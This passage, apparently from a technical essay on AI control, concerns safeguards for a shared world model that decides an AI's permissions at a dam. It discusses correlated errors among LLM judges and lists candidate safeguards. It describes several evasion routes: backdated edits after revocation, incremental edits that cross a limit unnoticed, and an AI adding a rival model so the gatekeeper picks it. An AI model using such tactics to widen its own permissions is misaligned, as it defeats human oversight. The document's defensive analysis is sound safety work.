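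With this design, honest copies converge no matter how many of the others are Byzantine, as long as the honest ones can communicate without going through dishonest ones. Duplicate identities therefore can't prevent convergence. By contrast, protocols that make computers agree on a single decision usually work only if fewer than a third of the computers are faulty. Kleppmann conjectures that the approach works for most CRDTs that exchange individual updates, but leaves detailed proofs and speed tests to later work.

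The guarantee doesn't cover whether edits are true. If a contractor enters "the valve passed its test" when there was no test, all honest participants' copies will converge on that claim. Signatures, which are optional in this design, show whose key signed an edit but not whether the edit is correct. Contributors can also backdate edits, and a banned contributor can return under another name.

An expert can also get edits accepted after losing permission to make them. Suppose the dam authority revokes an engineer's right to edit V. The engineer can still write an edit that refers only to edits from before the revocation. Every copy will accept it, because the check ignores anything the edit doesn't refer to, including the revocation. The gatekeeper should therefore read only versions that a trusted authority has signed.

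### Errors that language models share

Several AI assistants built on one model can have the same effect as duplicate identities even if nobody intends to cheat. Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

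Newer experiments use the formula above to calculate how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product data for online shops.

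| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Panel for product data (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Unanimity among models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Better voting formulas closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have had, even when the formulas could use the correct answers. Human annotators' errors were more independent than the models' errors.

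A panel with more independent votes isn't always more accurate, though. A majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time on one test, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11 leading and open-weight models that was worth 3.8 independent votes. On a second test, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

Hossain and colleagues also tested ways to discount shared errors, which they estimated from a small set of questions with trusted answers. Giving less credit to agreement among correlated models worked well when most models failed together. When only a small group shared a weakness, counting the supporters outside that group worked better. However, their procedure for choosing a method selected plain majority voting on each of eight collections of factual claims. A safety team should therefore test a discount on its own questions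 before using it.

Majority voting can also discard a correct minority answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. For the few claims that determine permissions, it seems better to record every assistant's answer and have a person examine the disagreements. But this won't catch errors that all the assistants share.

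### Assistants that edit the model constraining them

AI assistants can also write faster than people can review. If a world model accepted two edits per second and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, checking them all would take about 1,800 people working full time. Software therefore has to choose which edits people see, starting with those that could change a permission.

The software should compare the current model with the last version that people approved, because checking each edit separately can miss a large change made in small steps. Suppose the valve has to close within 90 seconds, and an assistant lowers its recorded closing time from 110 seconds to 80, one second at a time. Only the edit from 91 to 90 affects the permission, and it looks trivial.

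The AI that operates the gates might be asked to help write the world model, since it has detailed records of how they behave. Its edits could be biased even if it doesn't intend to deceive. For example, if its training rewarded it for delivering water, it may have learned to favour assumptions that let it open the gates. It seems reasonable to let such an AI propose edits, but neither it nor another copy of it should approve them.

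The AI's warnings also need review, because a warning about the alternative can lead the gatekeeper to choose the AI. In the earlier example where nobody can reach the dam, the gatekeeper chooses the backup controller because its worst-case risk is 0.02, compared with 0.05 for the AI. Suppose the AI then adds a rival model in which the backup's risk is 0.06 and its own is 0.01. The backup's worst-case risk rises to 0.06 while the AI's stays at 0.05, so the gatekeeper now chooses the AI. The rule that software may merge additional models automatically is therefore unsafe when refusing a plan means choosing another risky option.

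### Safeguards and the evidence for them

No published experiment seems to have tested a full set of safeguards on a world model that grants permissions. The table lists the main candidate safeguards and the nearest evidence for each, most of which comes from practical use rather than controlled tests.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it misses | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance | Entering claims in someone else's name | False claims in one's own name | Established cryptography, which doesn't test truth |
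| Rights by field | Outsiders changing V | A dishonest valve specialist | Wikipedia restricts editing by page, not by expertise |
| Separate author and reviewer | One person's lie or mistake | Errors or interests that both share | Tests of AI judges on benchmark questions |
| Stricter review of edits that loosen limits | Permissions based on one unchecked claim | False warnings about the alternatives | A logical argument, but no trial |
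| Delay | Permissions that take effect before anyone can object | Errors nobody notices | The Gene Ontology's comment periods |
| Rollback | Errors that stay in the model | Harm that has already happened | Routine reverts on Wikipedia |
| Appeal | Abuse by local administrators | Appeals that nobody acts on | Croatian Wikipedia, where outside help took years |

Signed provenance and verified identities should come first, because the other safeguards depend on them. For example, a rule that requires two people fails if one person can open two accounts. For AI assistants, the record should also name the underlying model, so that the software doesn't count one copy of a model as an independent reviewer of another copy's work.

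A second reviewer helps most if they make different errors from the first. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of false edits. If their errors were independent, 1% of false edits would get past both. With a correlation of 0.56, as among the three leading models in the table, about 6% would. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading and open-weight models. If the second reviewer were an open-weight model that missed 34% of false edits, about 4.4% would get past both, so the weaker model would be the better second reviewer, though it would probably also reject many correct edits, which people would then have to check. A valve engineer with a stopwatch would add evidence that neither AI has.

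A delay does little harm if it applies only to edits that loosen limits. With ten heavy storms a year, the chance of at least one during a seven-day wait is about 17%, and a human operator would have to work at the gates during that storm. The delay is useful only if someone is assigned to look for errors during it.

Rollbacks and appeals can also loosen limits on the AI. Rolling back B's edit would remove B's warning about the valve, and a contractor could appeal against the edit to get the warning removed. Requests for either should go through the same review as any other edit that could give the AI a permission.
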